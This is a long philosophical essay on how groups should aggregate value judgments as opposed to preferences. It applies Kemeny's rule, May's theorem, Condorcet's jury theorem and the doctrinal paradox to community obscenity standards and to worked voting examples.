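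Rabinowicz concludes that distance minimization suits judgments but not preferences, so Kemeny was wrong to apply it to preferences. Rabinowicz (2016) reaches the same conclusion in a longer treatment, *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences*, and also considers how far the collective ranking is likely to be from the true one, a question that arises only for judgments.

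The method can give an odd result when opinion divides three ways. Kawashima and Sukegawa's formula for each pair implies that Mill Street comes first only if more than half of *all* the voters put it first, counting those who put the sites level in that total. Suppose that 40 residents think Mill Street is better, 35 think Station Road is better, and 25 think the sites are equally good. The total distances are 95 for Mill Street (2 × 35 + 25), 105 for Station Road (2 × 40 + 25) and 75 for "equally good" (40 + 35). "Equally good" has the smallest total, so it becomes the town's collective judgment, although only a quarter of its adults think so. This is defensible as a compromise, because nobody is more than one step away from it, but it is rather misleading as a report of what the town believes. If the ballots recorded preferences and the town ignored the 25 who didn't mind, Mill Street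 would win by 40 to 35.

### Where the contrast weakens

People who call two sites equally good rarely mean *exactly* equal, which gives a defender of the Pareto condition a reply. Suppose the residents give marks out of ten. The 90 give both sites a 7, and the ten give Mill Street an 8 and Station Road a 7. Mill Street then averages 7.1 and Station Road 7.0, so Mill Street ranks higher, as the Pareto condition requires. The average still takes the 90 into account, because their marks reduce the gap from 1 to 0.1.

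So a group can give every judgment its full weight and still satisfy the Pareto condition if people supply marks and the group averages them. Rabinowicz's argument is about rankings, which cannot show that one site is better by a tenth of a mark. However, a few residents could move an average by exaggerating. Using the median mark for each site would prevent most of this, but both sites would then get 7 and tie.

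Rabinowicz also gives a case with three options in which Kemeny's rule satisfies the Pareto condition after all. Add a site on Canal Street, and suppose that three people judge the sites as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mill Street | Canal Street | Station Road |
| 2 | Canal Street | Mill Street and Station Road | – |
| 3 | Mill Street and Station Road | Canal Street | – |

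Two of the three people consider Mill Street and Station Road equally good. Two also put Mill Street above Canal Street, and two put Canal Street above Station Road. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, because the last two together imply that Mill Street is above Station Road. The first person's ranking has an average distance of 2 from the three ballots, while every ranking that puts Mill Street and Station Road level has an average of 7/3. Kemeny's rule therefore selects the first person's ranking, which puts Mill Street above Station Road.

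Rabinowicz treats this as a marginal point, and it doesn't restore the Pareto condition as a general rule for judgments. But it shows that when a majority judges two options equally good, that judgment may not prevail once other options are on the ballot. Kawashima and Sukegawa prove that, roughly, two options must stay tied if a tie fits the ballots better than either strict order does, and if a tie fits at least as well as either strict order for every other pair of options in the same cycle of majorities. In the example, the pair of Mill Street and Canal Street doesn't meet these conditions.

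The contrast between judgments and preferences can also disappear when the group needs only one option. Suppose a committee of 100 must recommend a single site, and its members judge the sites as the town did, with ten favoring Mill Street and 90 calling the sites equal. All 100 think no site is better than Mill Street, but only 90 think no site is better than Station Road. The committee should therefore recommend Mill Street, as it would if it were counting preferences. Rabinowicz accepts this point, which he credits to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The difference between judgments and preferences thus matters most when a group has to state what is true, as a court does when it declares a community's standard, and less when it only has to choose an option.

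### "Permissible" and "I don't mind"

Rabinowicz writes about rankings, but a permissibility judgment is a yes or a no. Applying the argument to community standards therefore extends it, and only part of it carries over.

Distance minimization carries over easily from preferences to judgments. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) defines the distance between two sets of yes-or-no answers as the number of questions on which they differ. With a single question, the answer with the smallest average distance is the one that most people gave. If 60 residents judge the nightclub permissible and 40 do not, "permissible" has an average distance of 0.4 from their answers and "impermissible" has 0.6. For judgments on many separate works, the method amounts to a majority vote on each, as long as the questions are not logically connected.

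The Pareto condition has no exact counterpart for judgments, because a yes-or-no question doesn't allow the answer "equal." But an official could easily make the mistake of applying similar reasoning to people who judge the club permissible. A woman who holds this view thinks the owner may either open the club or leave the site empty. Because she doesn't insist on either, the official might count her as indifferent. He might then conclude that the town should side with the residents who condemn the club, since they care about the outcome and nobody else demands a club.

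This reasoning is reasonable for preferences. If ten residents want the club closed and 90 don't care either way, closing it satisfies ten people and frustrates no other resident, though the owner may object. But the same reasoning gives a bad result for judgments. If ten residents judge the club impermissible and 90 judge it permissible, the ten would set the standard for the whole town. American judges gave up the *Hicklin* test largely to stop the most sensitive readers from having that power.

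The woman's view that the club is permissible contradicts the view of the ten who condemn it, just as "equally good" contradicts "better." An official looking for the town's standard has to count her, but he may leave out a man who has never thought about the question, because that man has made no judgment.

The same reasoning affects whom an official should ask. Boulder's license applicants take petitions around the streets near a proposed bar, and this focus on nearby residents makes sense because they will have to live with the result. Someone collecting judgments instead of preferences has less reason to favor the neighbors, who may know more about the noise but also have more reason to let their wishes influence their answers.

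### Strength of feeling

Counting how many people are on each side ignores how strongly they feel. This omission matters for preferences, and Harsanyi's average utility is one attempt to correct it.

For judgments the correction is harder to justify, partly because "feeling strongly" can mean several things. A resident may badly want the club to stay closed, be very sure that it is impermissible, or think that opening it would be a grave wrong. How badly she wants it closed is no evidence about whether it is permissible, and if anything is a reason to check her answer for bias. Her certainty might be evidence if people who are sure tend to be right, but plenty of people are sure of things that are false. A group has a better reason to give some people's judgments extra weight if it knows they have been reliable in the past.

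Her view of how grave the wrong would be is part of her judgment, and it may well matter to a legislature setting a penalty. But it does not give her "no" more weight when the question is only whether the club is permissible. If it did, a few people who regarded the club as an abomination could outweigh a much larger number who calmly thought it acceptable. The majority could not match their intensity, because there is no very intense way of thinking that something is merely allowed.

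### Putting a price on a judgment

Economists often measure the strength of a preference in money. In cost-benefit analysis, an official adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits and recommends the policy if the total exceeds its costs. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), objects that this method treats people's judgments as if they were wants. He begins with Lewiston, a New York town near a store of radioactive waste from the first atomic bombs. Parents there feared their children would get leukemia. They wanted to know whether the risk was justified and were unimpressed by an analysis of how much they would pay to avoid it.

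Sagoff distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they think is right for the community as citizens, and uses himself as an example. He once saved fifty dollars by getting a couple of traffic tickets fixed, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He loves his car and hates the bus, but votes for candidates who promise to tax gasoline to pay for public transportation.

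According to Sagoff, cost-benefit analysts treat "this is right" as "I want this" and ask how much the speaker would pay for it. He says they make an exception only for the belief that policy should be efficient. Economists are expected to defend that belief with reasons, not to say what they would pay for it to prevail, and Sagoff wants everyone else's opinions treated the same way. He quotes two economists who wrote that there is an "optimal number of abortions," and that opponents could eliminate abortion if they felt strongly enough to outbid the people who wanted one. Sagoff answers that the case for abortion must stand on its merits, and that payment can't settle it any more than it can make three the square root of six.

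In a later book, *The Economy of the Earth*, Sagoff called this error a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as a kind of thing it is not. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, reports a comparison the book makes with a criminal trial. It would be absurd to decide the verdict by asking the jurors which one they would prefer, before they had heard any evidence, and then calculating which produced the larger net benefit.

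Keat agrees that pricing moral judgments is a category mistake but thinks that Sagoff applies the charge too widely. A man may value a clean river because he enjoys walking beside it, or because he thinks it wrong to pollute rivers. Only the second reason is a moral judgment. If he refuses to put a price on his walks, he may just mean that money cannot replace them, as someone might say of a friendship. His refusal is still a problem for cost-benefit analysis, but not because the analysis has mistaken a moral judgment for a preference.

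Keat also questions Sagoff's classroom experiment. Many of Sagoff's students said they would visit Disney's planned ski resort in a near-wilderness area of Sequoia National Park, but nearly all of them opposed building it. Sagoff saw a conflict between the students' wishes as consumers and their values as citizens. Keat suggests asking them about other people's enjoyment of the resort instead of their own. They would then have to weigh protecting nature against the resort's benefit to the public, and both are matters for a citizen's judgment. A student who favored the resort because it benefits the public would not be voting selfishly.

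Keat adds that citizens might decide, after debate, that cost-benefit analysis is the best way to settle environmental questions. They would be judging that the answers should depend on people's preferences, much as a parent judges that the children should choose their own treat. This answers part of Sagoff's charge, because using prices to measure wants is not confused when people have good reason to think that the answers should depend on wants. But the decision to use prices would still be a judgment, and the citizens could not make it by adding up what each of them would pay.

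In *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, the economist Karine Nyborg (1996) accepts that people have both roles and asks what happens when surveys mix them. She gives each person two rankings, one of what is good for that person and one of what is good for society. When a survey asks how much someone would pay to protect a marsh, it is often unclear which ranking the answer reflects.

Suppose a survey asks Ann and Ben how much protecting a marsh is worth. Protection is worth $10 to Ann and $4 to Ben, and a dollar means the same to each of them, so the total benefit is $14. Ann answers as a consumer and says $10. Ben answers as a citizen, imagines that the decision rests on him alone, and says $14 because he counts Ann's benefit as well as his own. Adding their answers gives $24, which counts Ann's benefit twice, although both of them may believe that everyone's interests should count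 equally.

The distortion can become very large as the number of people grows. Nyborg considers someone in Norway, which then had 4.3 million inhabitants, who would pay a tenth of a cent a year for her own share of some benefit. If she thinks everyone else gains as much as she does, and answers as though she alone were responsible, the same calculation gives $4,300 a year. In practice her income would limit what she offered, but a few such answers could dominate the total.

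Some evidence suggests that people answer in different roles. Nyborg cites a survey by Schkade and Payne (1993) about protecting migrating waterfowl from waste-oil ponds. In that survey, 41 percent of respondents mentioned that nobody would have to give very much if everyone did their part. They offered an average of $33, compared with $99 for the whole sample. Nyborg reads their answers as estimates of a fair share in a worthwhile public project. This seems plausible, though some of them may only have been wondering whether the scheme would raise enough money.

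Nyborg considers two remedies. Interviewers could tell people to think only of their own benefit, but many would find that confusing, and some would object to being told to think selfishly about nature. Interviewers could instead ask everyone to answer as a citizen. The answers would then be of the same kind, but Nyborg sees no clear reason why a government should base its decisions on their total. Nyborg, an economist, largely agrees with Sagoff on this point. Other economists also took the problem seriously. The published version, *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (2000), won an award in environmental economics in 2002. In the citation, EAERE, the European association in that field, repeated the warning that totals are hard to interpret unless researchers know which role people took.

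In the nightclub town, what residents would pay as consumers does not address whether the club is permissible, even if they answer honestly. Suppose each of the 70 residents who want the club closed would pay $20 to close it, and each of the 30 who want it open would pay $30 to keep it open. The totals are $1,400 and $900, so closing the club is worth $500 more to the residents than opening it. Yet half of the 70 who would pay to close it believe the owner is entitled to open it.

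## When a majority of judgments is evidence of a right answer

Some defenders of majority rule argue that it treats everyone's wishes equally, and others that it tends to find the correct answer. Equal treatment is a good reason to accept the town's 70 to 30 vote that it doesn't want the nightclub, because that vote was meant only to count what residents wanted. It is a weaker reason to accept the 60 to 40 vote that the club is permissible, because a resident on the losing side could agree that the count was fair and still ask why the majority should be right.

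For Kornhauser and Sager, a procedure for combining preferences should have authenticity, meaning that it correctly reflects what the members want, while a procedure for combining judgments should have accuracy, meaning that it tends to reach correct results. The three children's vote could be authentic even if it sends them to a terrible movie. The stewards' vote could correctly reflect what all three believe and still be inaccurate if the jockey did nothing wrong.

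### Treating wishes equally

The best-known argument for the fairness of majority rule is a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that satisfies four axioms. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes each person's vote as +1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for indifference, and writes the group's decision in the same way. The axioms are:

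1. Decisiveness: every list of votes produces exactly one result, which may be a tie.
2. Equality: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
3. Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one more person moves toward it, that option wins.

The proof starts with equality, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the sides are level and everyone switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one indifferent person then joins a side, that side wins by positive responsiveness, and further supporters cannot undo its win. Three people who can each vote +1, 0 or −1 can produce 27 different lists of votes, so there are 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion, and only majority rule meets all the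 conditions.

In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) asks why courts decide cases by bare majorities. He finds the four axioms plausible for citizens, whose opinions a democracy should respect equally, but is less sure about judges. Nebraska abandons neutrality by requiring five of its seven supreme court judges to agree before they strike down a statute. Criminal juries must be unanimous, or nearly so, out of fairness to the defendant rather than to the jurors. A bookseller on trial for obscenity could likewise say that treating the jurors equally does not make the verdict fair to him.

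### Condorcet's jury theorem

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens who vote on a law are giving judgments. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that the assembly asks people whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not exactly whether they approve of it. In his view, counting their answers reveals the general will, so a citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken. The general will is roughly what the citizens will in common for the good of all, though Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, notes how little scholars agree about it.

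On this account, a citizen who loses a vote resembles the outvoted steward, not the outvoted child. But Rousseau still needs a reason to think that the minority is mistaken rather than the majority, and Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 offers one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes two possible answers, one of which is correct regardless of how people vote. It also assumes that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than 0.5, and that voters are independent, so one voter's being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is correct rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty.

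With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. For any odd number *n*, one adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for all *k* greater than *n*/2

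Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The table gives the results for three cases, the last of which drops the assumption of independence:

| Voters | Each right with chance 0.6 | Each right with chance 0.4 | Chance 0.6 on average, but errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.642 |
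| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.711 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.750 |

If voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, the group must be much larger for its majority to be reliable. When each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 58 percent of the time, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98 percent.

In the second case, the members of a group are usually wrong, and enlarging the group makes its majority more likely to be wrong. People can be right half the time by guessing, but Condorcet knew that they could do worse, and he blamed prejudice. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, quote his warning that a very large assembly will combine "great ignorance with many prejudices" on many matters. Enlarging an assembly may therefore lower its members' accuracy. Prejudice is common on questions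 of decency, so nobody can assume that *p* is above one half for them.

In the third case, everyone relies on the same newspaper report about noise from clubs. The report is sound with probability 0.75, in which case each voter is right 70 percent of the time. Otherwise it is misleading, and each is right only 30 percent of the time. A voter's overall accuracy is still 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. But when the report is misleading, most voters are likely to be wrong, and adding more voters who have read it does not help. However large the town, the majority is never right more than 75 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result and describes it as more realistic than Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are almost infallible.

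The size of the majority matters too. Waldron doubts that a five to four vote among experts tells anyone much, and Condorcet's assumptions partly bear him out. Suppose that both answers were equally likely before the vote, and that each voter's accuracy is the same whichever answer is correct. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favor by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. So only the margin counts:

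odds that the majority is right = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^margin

At an accuracy of 0.6, a five to four vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance of being right, which is no better than asking one judge. The town's 60 to 40 vote has a margin of 20, which gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1. A show of hands about a nightclub doesn't justify that much confidence, and the most likely flaw in the calculation is the assumption that the residents judged independently. If they had all relied on the newspaper report, the same vote would give odds of about three to one.

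### Estlund and Waldron on Rousseau

The political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld argued in 1988 that Condorcet's theorem explains Rousseau's confidence in voting. In 1989, the philosopher David Estlund agreed that Rousseau's citizens give opinions about an independent fact, but disputed Grofman and Feld's explanation of why Rousseau feared factions, which was that bloc voting reduces the number of independent votes. Estlund suggested that a faction might make up for this if it settled its position by a majority vote of its members, since that position could be more accurate than the average member's.

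He thought the more serious problem was that members of a faction answer the wrong question. They are asked whether a law is good for everyone, but they answer whether it is good for the faction. Rousseau similarly says that a man who sells his vote is "answering a different question from the one he was asked." The theorem does not apply to such votes, because votes on different questions do not pool the voters' knowledge.

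Grofman and Feld replied with a calculation for nine equally accurate voters with *p* above one half. If the voters divide into three groups of three, and each group votes as a bloc for whatever its majority favors, they are always less accurate than nine separate voters, but by at most about two percentage points. A faction of five that controls the outcome lowers accuracy more, from 0.733 to 0.683 when *p* is 0.6. So Estlund was wrong about democratic factions of equally accurate voters, but the small losses suggest that he was right to worry more about the question people answer.

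Waldron raised a different difficulty, that Rousseau did not think ordinary voters were very accurate. Rousseau wrote that the people always will the good but do not always see it, and he wanted an almost superhuman lawgiver to guide them. Waldron thought public discussion, rather than a lawgiver, might make voters more accurate. He denied that discussion would violate the independence assumption. In his view, a voter loses her independence if she supports a law just because her neighbor does, but not if her neighbor's arguments persuade her. He would measure accuracy after the discussion, just before the vote.

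This only partly solves the problem. If a fluent speaker gives a whole meeting the same false figure about noise, people will still tend to be wrong together, even though nobody is copying anyone's vote. If we treat that meeting as a separate case, the votes are independent once everyone has heard the figure, but the voters' accuracy may well be below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension, since the facts one must hold fixed to make votes independent often include some that mislead everybody.

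### When accuracy requires unequal votes

A group that cares only about accuracy may have to give up some of May's axioms. Grofman and Feld report that when voters are independent, the most accurate rule weights each vote in proportion to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. They consider nine people, three with an accuracy of 0.9 and six with 0.6. The weights are about 2.20 and 0.41, so if the three experts split two to one, the other six can overrule the majority of the experts only if all six vote against it. This rule is right 97 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for simple majority rule.

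Weighting the children's votes in this way would be insulting, but weighting the stewards' votes would be sensible if films of past races showed that one steward was usually right. There is no comparable record for judgments about decency, so an official who wanted to give extra weight to the most reliable residents would first have to decide which past answers were correct, and would probably favor people who agreed with her.

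A voting rule also need not be neutral when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Kornhauser and Sager point out that requiring more than a simple majority changes which errors a court tends to make. Suppose that five jurors, each right 60 percent of the time, decide whether a film violates the community's standard. Under simple majority rule, they would condemn an acceptable film about 32 percent of the time. Requiring four votes to condemn would lower that figure to 9 percent, but the jurors would then condemn only 34 percent of the films that do violate the standard, instead of 68 percent. Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is much worse than letting the guilty go could accept that trade-off.

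### Whether there is a standard to find

The theorem assumes a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If the question is whether the nightclub is really permissible, and there are moral facts, the 60 to 40 vote may be evidence about them. But the test in American obscenity law is the community's standard, not moral truth. On Miller's aggregation hypothesis, that standard depends on the residents' own judgments.

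If a community's standard is whatever most residents judge it to be, the majority is right by definition, even if every resident decided by tossing a coin. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) makes this objection to using the theorem to interpret Rousseau. It reads him as holding that the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not just strong evidence of it, so the majority has nothing independent to be right about. That reading is hard to reconcile with the passages, cited in the 1989 exchange, in which Rousseau says that the people can judge badly. But the objection applies directly to a community standard defined as majority opinion.

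The circularity is easy to miss because the arithmetic still works. In a town that splits 60 to 40, a resident picked at random agrees with the majority 60 percent of the time, and most of a random group of three will agree with it with probability 0.648. These figures measure only how well a small sample predicts the town, even if someone calls the first an accuracy and the second the probability of reaching the right answer. Waldron makes a related point about drawing balls from an urn that holds 60 black balls and 40 white ones. The chance that most of three balls are black is also 0.648, and it has nothing to do with truth.

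Jurors can be right or wrong about the community's standard when a judge has told them to estimate it instead of giving their own opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the correct answer may be a fact that people have created, as long as they created it before the group decides. If most adults in a county find a film patently offensive on the morning of the trial, nothing the jurors say that afternoon will change that.

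Even then, the theorem helps only if the jurors answer the same question and don't share errors. Jurors who have all seen a noisy campaign against a bookshop may all overestimate how many people object to it. Jurors who disagree about how large a majority sets the standard answer different questions, which is Estlund's objection to factions. The court would have to choose a rule for combining the residents' judgments before anyone could measure the jurors' accuracy.

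Estlund adds that replacing preferences with judgments does not automatically avoid Arrow's theorem. If the common good depends on how the options rank according to each individual's interests, Arrow's result applies to the common good itself, not only to voting. Grofman and Feld answer that the public interest may depend on more than the interests of people now alive. A defender of community standards cannot easily give that answer while holding that the standard depends entirely on present residents. Miller uses axioms to test whether any acceptable rule can produce such a standard.

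### Ballots that mix wishes with judgments

An official often cannot tell whether people have expressed a judgment or a preference. Rabinowicz observes that committee members sometimes vote for what they prefer when the committee wants their impartial judgment, and that voters in a referendum sometimes give a judgment while others vote for what they want. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 that mixing the two can have bad results.

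Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives his example. Option A is in the interests of 40 percent of voters, and B is in the interests of the other 60 percent. Only 20 percent of voters, spread evenly across both groups, believe that A is better for the common good. Everyone who would gain from A votes for their own interests, while everyone who would gain from B votes for what they believe is the common good. A gets the votes of the entire first group and a fifth of the second, which is 40 + 12 = 52 percent of all voters. A wins even though it serves a minority and only 20 percent of voters think it is better for the common good.

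The same thing can happen with judgments of permissibility. Suppose that 100 adults vote on an act, and that some vote according to what they want and others according to what they judge permissible:

| Number of adults | Judge the act permissible? | Want it? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No | No, following their wishes |
| 20 | No | Yes | No, following their judgment |
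| 20 | No | No | No |
| **Total: 100** | **60 yes, 40 no** | **60 yes, 40 no** | **40 yes, 60 no** |

The act loses 60 to 40, even though 60 people want it and 60 judge it permissible. The second and third groups both reasonably vote no, the second because it dislikes the act and the third because it thinks its own enjoyment doesn't justify a wrong. If the second group voted on whether the act is permissible and the third on whether it wants the act, the act would win 80 to 20. The official would see only the final count, which could be anything from 40 to 80 in favor, depending on why people voted as they did.

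Wolff's own example depends on some voters being mistaken about the common good. In the permissibility example, the vote misrepresents both people's wishes and their judgments, even if none of those judgments is mistaken. It is therefore not an authentic record of their wishes, and it would be a poor basis for claims about accuracy.

Mixed motives also undermine Condorcet's theorem. Suppose the nightclub is permissible, but 30 percent of residents vote against it simply because they dislike it. The other 70 percent vote on their judgment and are right 60 percent of the time. On average, only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the town will vote correctly, so a larger town would be more likely to get the answer wrong. If half of the 30 percent instead voted for the club because they wanted to dance, the average would rise to 57 percent, and a large town would probably get it right. Estlund thinks Rousseau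 may have hoped that small biases would cancel out in this way, but the neighbors of a nightclub mostly lean in the same direction.

The town could ask both questions on one ballot. If everyone in the table answered honestly, the official would learn that 60 people want the act and 60 judge it permissible. But a resident who cared only about stopping it could tick "impermissible," and the official could not ask her why if the ballot were secret.

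## Why reasons matter when judgments are combined: the doctrinal paradox

An official who could ask residents why they voted as they did would still have to decide whether their reasons should affect the result. This is harder for judgments than for preferences, because each reason for a decision can have majority support even when a majority rejects the decision.

Kornhauser and Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose that three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges see the case like this:

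| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge applies the law correctly to her own findings. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each of the two issues and then apply the law to the results, the plaintiff wins. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. It arises because only Judge 1 is in the majority on both issues, so hers is the only vote for liability.

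### The same pattern in an obscenity case

Suppose three jurors agree that a film lacks serious value. Under the *Miller* test, the film is then obscene if it both appeals to the prurient interest and is patently offensive.

| | Prurient? | Patently offensive? | Obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

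A jury that must be unanimous avoids the paradox, since jurors who all accept each element also all accept both. But obscenity jurors are supposed to apply the community's standards, and the community can divide in the same way. Suppose a third of a town's adults agree with each juror in the table. If the real jurors take the average person's view to be the majority's, they will correctly find that most adults consider the film prurient and most consider it offensive. They will then convict, even though two-thirds of adults think the film is not obscene.

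The distributor could fairly complain that most of his neighbors would have acquitted him. The prosecutor could reply that the law requires the community's view of each element, and that the neighbors who would acquit disagree about which element is missing.

The gap can be wider when the jurors also disagree about value. Rabinowicz describes a three-premise pattern that fits this case. One juror finds the film prurient and offensive but thinks it has serious value. Another finds it prurient and worthless but not offensive, and the third finds it offensive and worthless but not prurient. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so voting on the conditions would condemn a film that no juror considers obscene.

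### Why the three friends have no problem

The friends choosing a restaurant divide in much the same way as the judges. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, and Jane cares about the walk:

| | Better food | More convenient | Chooses by | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | Bistro | – | Quality | Bistro |
| Lisa | Ribs | – | Quality | Ribs |
| Jane | Ribs | Bistro | Convenience | Bistro |
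| **Majority** | **Ribs** | **–** | **Quality** | **Bistro** |

If the friends voted on how to choose a restaurant, Patricia and Lisa would make food quality the test. Lisa and Jane would then vote that the rib restaurant has the better food, and the three would go there, although Patricia and Jane both want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager say this case is paradoxical only in form. The friends should go to the bistro, because Jane's vote counts whatever her reason.

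Majority rule suits the friends because it treats them as equals and roughly maximizes their welfare, and both aims concern what each friend wants overall. If Lisa complains, the others can defend voting without defending Jane's dislike of walking. Kornhauser and Sager think many political decisions, such as which public projects to fund and how generously, work the same way.

The judges owe the losing party an explanation. If they vote only on liability, the court can tell the plaintiff that she has lost, but not why. It cannot say that there was no contract or no breach, because a majority rejects each explanation. A group therefore has grounds to consider the reasons behind its members' judgments, even though it can ignore the reasons behind their preferences.

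### Judgments of fact

Kornhauser and Sager do not think votes on reasons should always prevail, even for judgments. They imagine a community considering drastic cuts in car emissions. Everyone agrees that the cuts are justified if and only if global warming will otherwise be severe and no new technology will prevent it. Three expert policymakers split over these two claims the same way the judges split over the contract.

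Much then depends on how sure the experts are. If an expert's grounds for the two claims are independent, the probability she gives to both being true should be the product of the probabilities she gives to each. These invented figures show two ways in which the experts might reach the same yes-or-no answers:

| | Warming will be severe | No technology will prevent it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less confident** | | | |
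| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Expert 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Expert 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| **More confident** | | | |
| Expert 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Expert 3 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Suppose an expert votes yes on anything she thinks more likely than not. In both groups, each claim passes by two to one, so voting on the claims leads to the cuts. In the less confident group, this is a poor result, because even Expert 1 thinks the two claims are probably not both true. In the more confident group, the experts would reject the cuts by two to one if they voted directly, although their average probability that the cuts are needed is 0.59. Voting on the claims seems to serve that group better. (A community might reasonably act on a much smaller chance of disaster, but that is a question about how cautious to be.)

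Experts can also be more certain of a conclusion than of the reasons they give for it. An experienced engineer may be confident that a bridge is unsafe before she can say which part will fail. If her colleagues counted only her opinions about the parts, they would miss some of what she knows.

### Judgments of value

With moral judgments, it can be unclear which judgment is the reason and which is the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager describe a community considering whether to ease its restrictions on abortion. A third of its members think abortion takes a person's life and want to keep the restrictions. Another third think the restrictions violate gender equality, and the remaining third think they violate women's autonomy. Neither of these last two groups accepts the other's principle.

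Each principle would lose a vote by two to one, yet two-thirds of the community consider the restrictions unjust. Kornhauser and Sager argue that this shared conviction can be the community's reason for changing the law. People often test moral principles against cases they feel sure about, and a woman may be more certain that the restrictions are unjust than of the principle she uses to explain why.

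The same argument applies to community standards. Miller's definition of an individual standard leaves out the person's reasons. Suppose a third of residents condemn a film out of piety, a third condemn it out of concern for the actors, and a third accept it. Two-thirds condemn the film, but a court that put each objection to a vote would clear it, since only a third of residents hold each one. In the jurors' case, voting on reasons led to condemnation instead. The results differ because the law requires jurors to find both elements, while a resident needs only one objection to condemn the film.

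I find Kornhauser and Sager persuasive about people who are surer of their verdict than of the principle behind it, but less so about people whose verdict rests entirely on one belief. If half the residents who condemn the film do so only because they have heard that the actors were underpaid, and the other half only because they have heard that the director is a criminal, their agreement is partly an accident and could disappear as soon as someone checked the facts.

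### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

Under a premise-based procedure, a group votes on the reasons for a decision and deduces the decision from the results. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the decision.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the premise-based procedure for democratic groups in general. As Kornhauser and Sager report his view, a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that require the decision and the members have had a proper chance to contest those principles. Someone who loses can then dispute the group's reasons, as she could dispute a single official's.

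This argument works well for courts, where legal doctrine lists the issues. Kornhauser and Sager doubt that it works for legislatures, which have no such list. Legislators can amend, split or combine proposals, so whether they vote on a reason or on a whole bill often depends on accidents of procedure.

A legislature would also need to be consistent over time. Suppose that one law is justified only if A is true and B is false, another only if both are false, and a third only if both are true. A legislature that passed all three by voting on reasons would have contradicted itself on both A and B, so its votes would hardly justify the laws to someone who objected. Legislators could avoid this by treating earlier votes on A and B as binding, but then the opinions of people who may have left office years before would govern them.

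The problem can also arise when representatives vote on the public's behalf. Two-thirds of the public may support a law for the same reason, while their representatives support it but disagree about why. If the representatives voted on each reason separately, they could defeat a law that most of them and most of the public wanted.

Kornhauser and Sager reject a fixed rule even for courts. They would let the judges take a "meta-vote" in each case on which procedure to use. A meta-vote is flexible, but the judges would usually know which procedure favored the party they wanted to win. In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 could choose to vote on the conclusion simply because the defendant would then escape liability.

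Neither procedure is always more accurate. When the law requires two elements, the premise-based procedure condemns every film that the conclusion-based procedure condemns, and some others besides. If most jurors find both elements, each element must have a majority, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that each of three jurors is right about each element 70 percent of the time, independently of the other jurors and the other element:

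| | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Film has both elements: chance of condemning it | 61% | 49% |
| Film has only one element: chance of condemning it | 17% | 11% |

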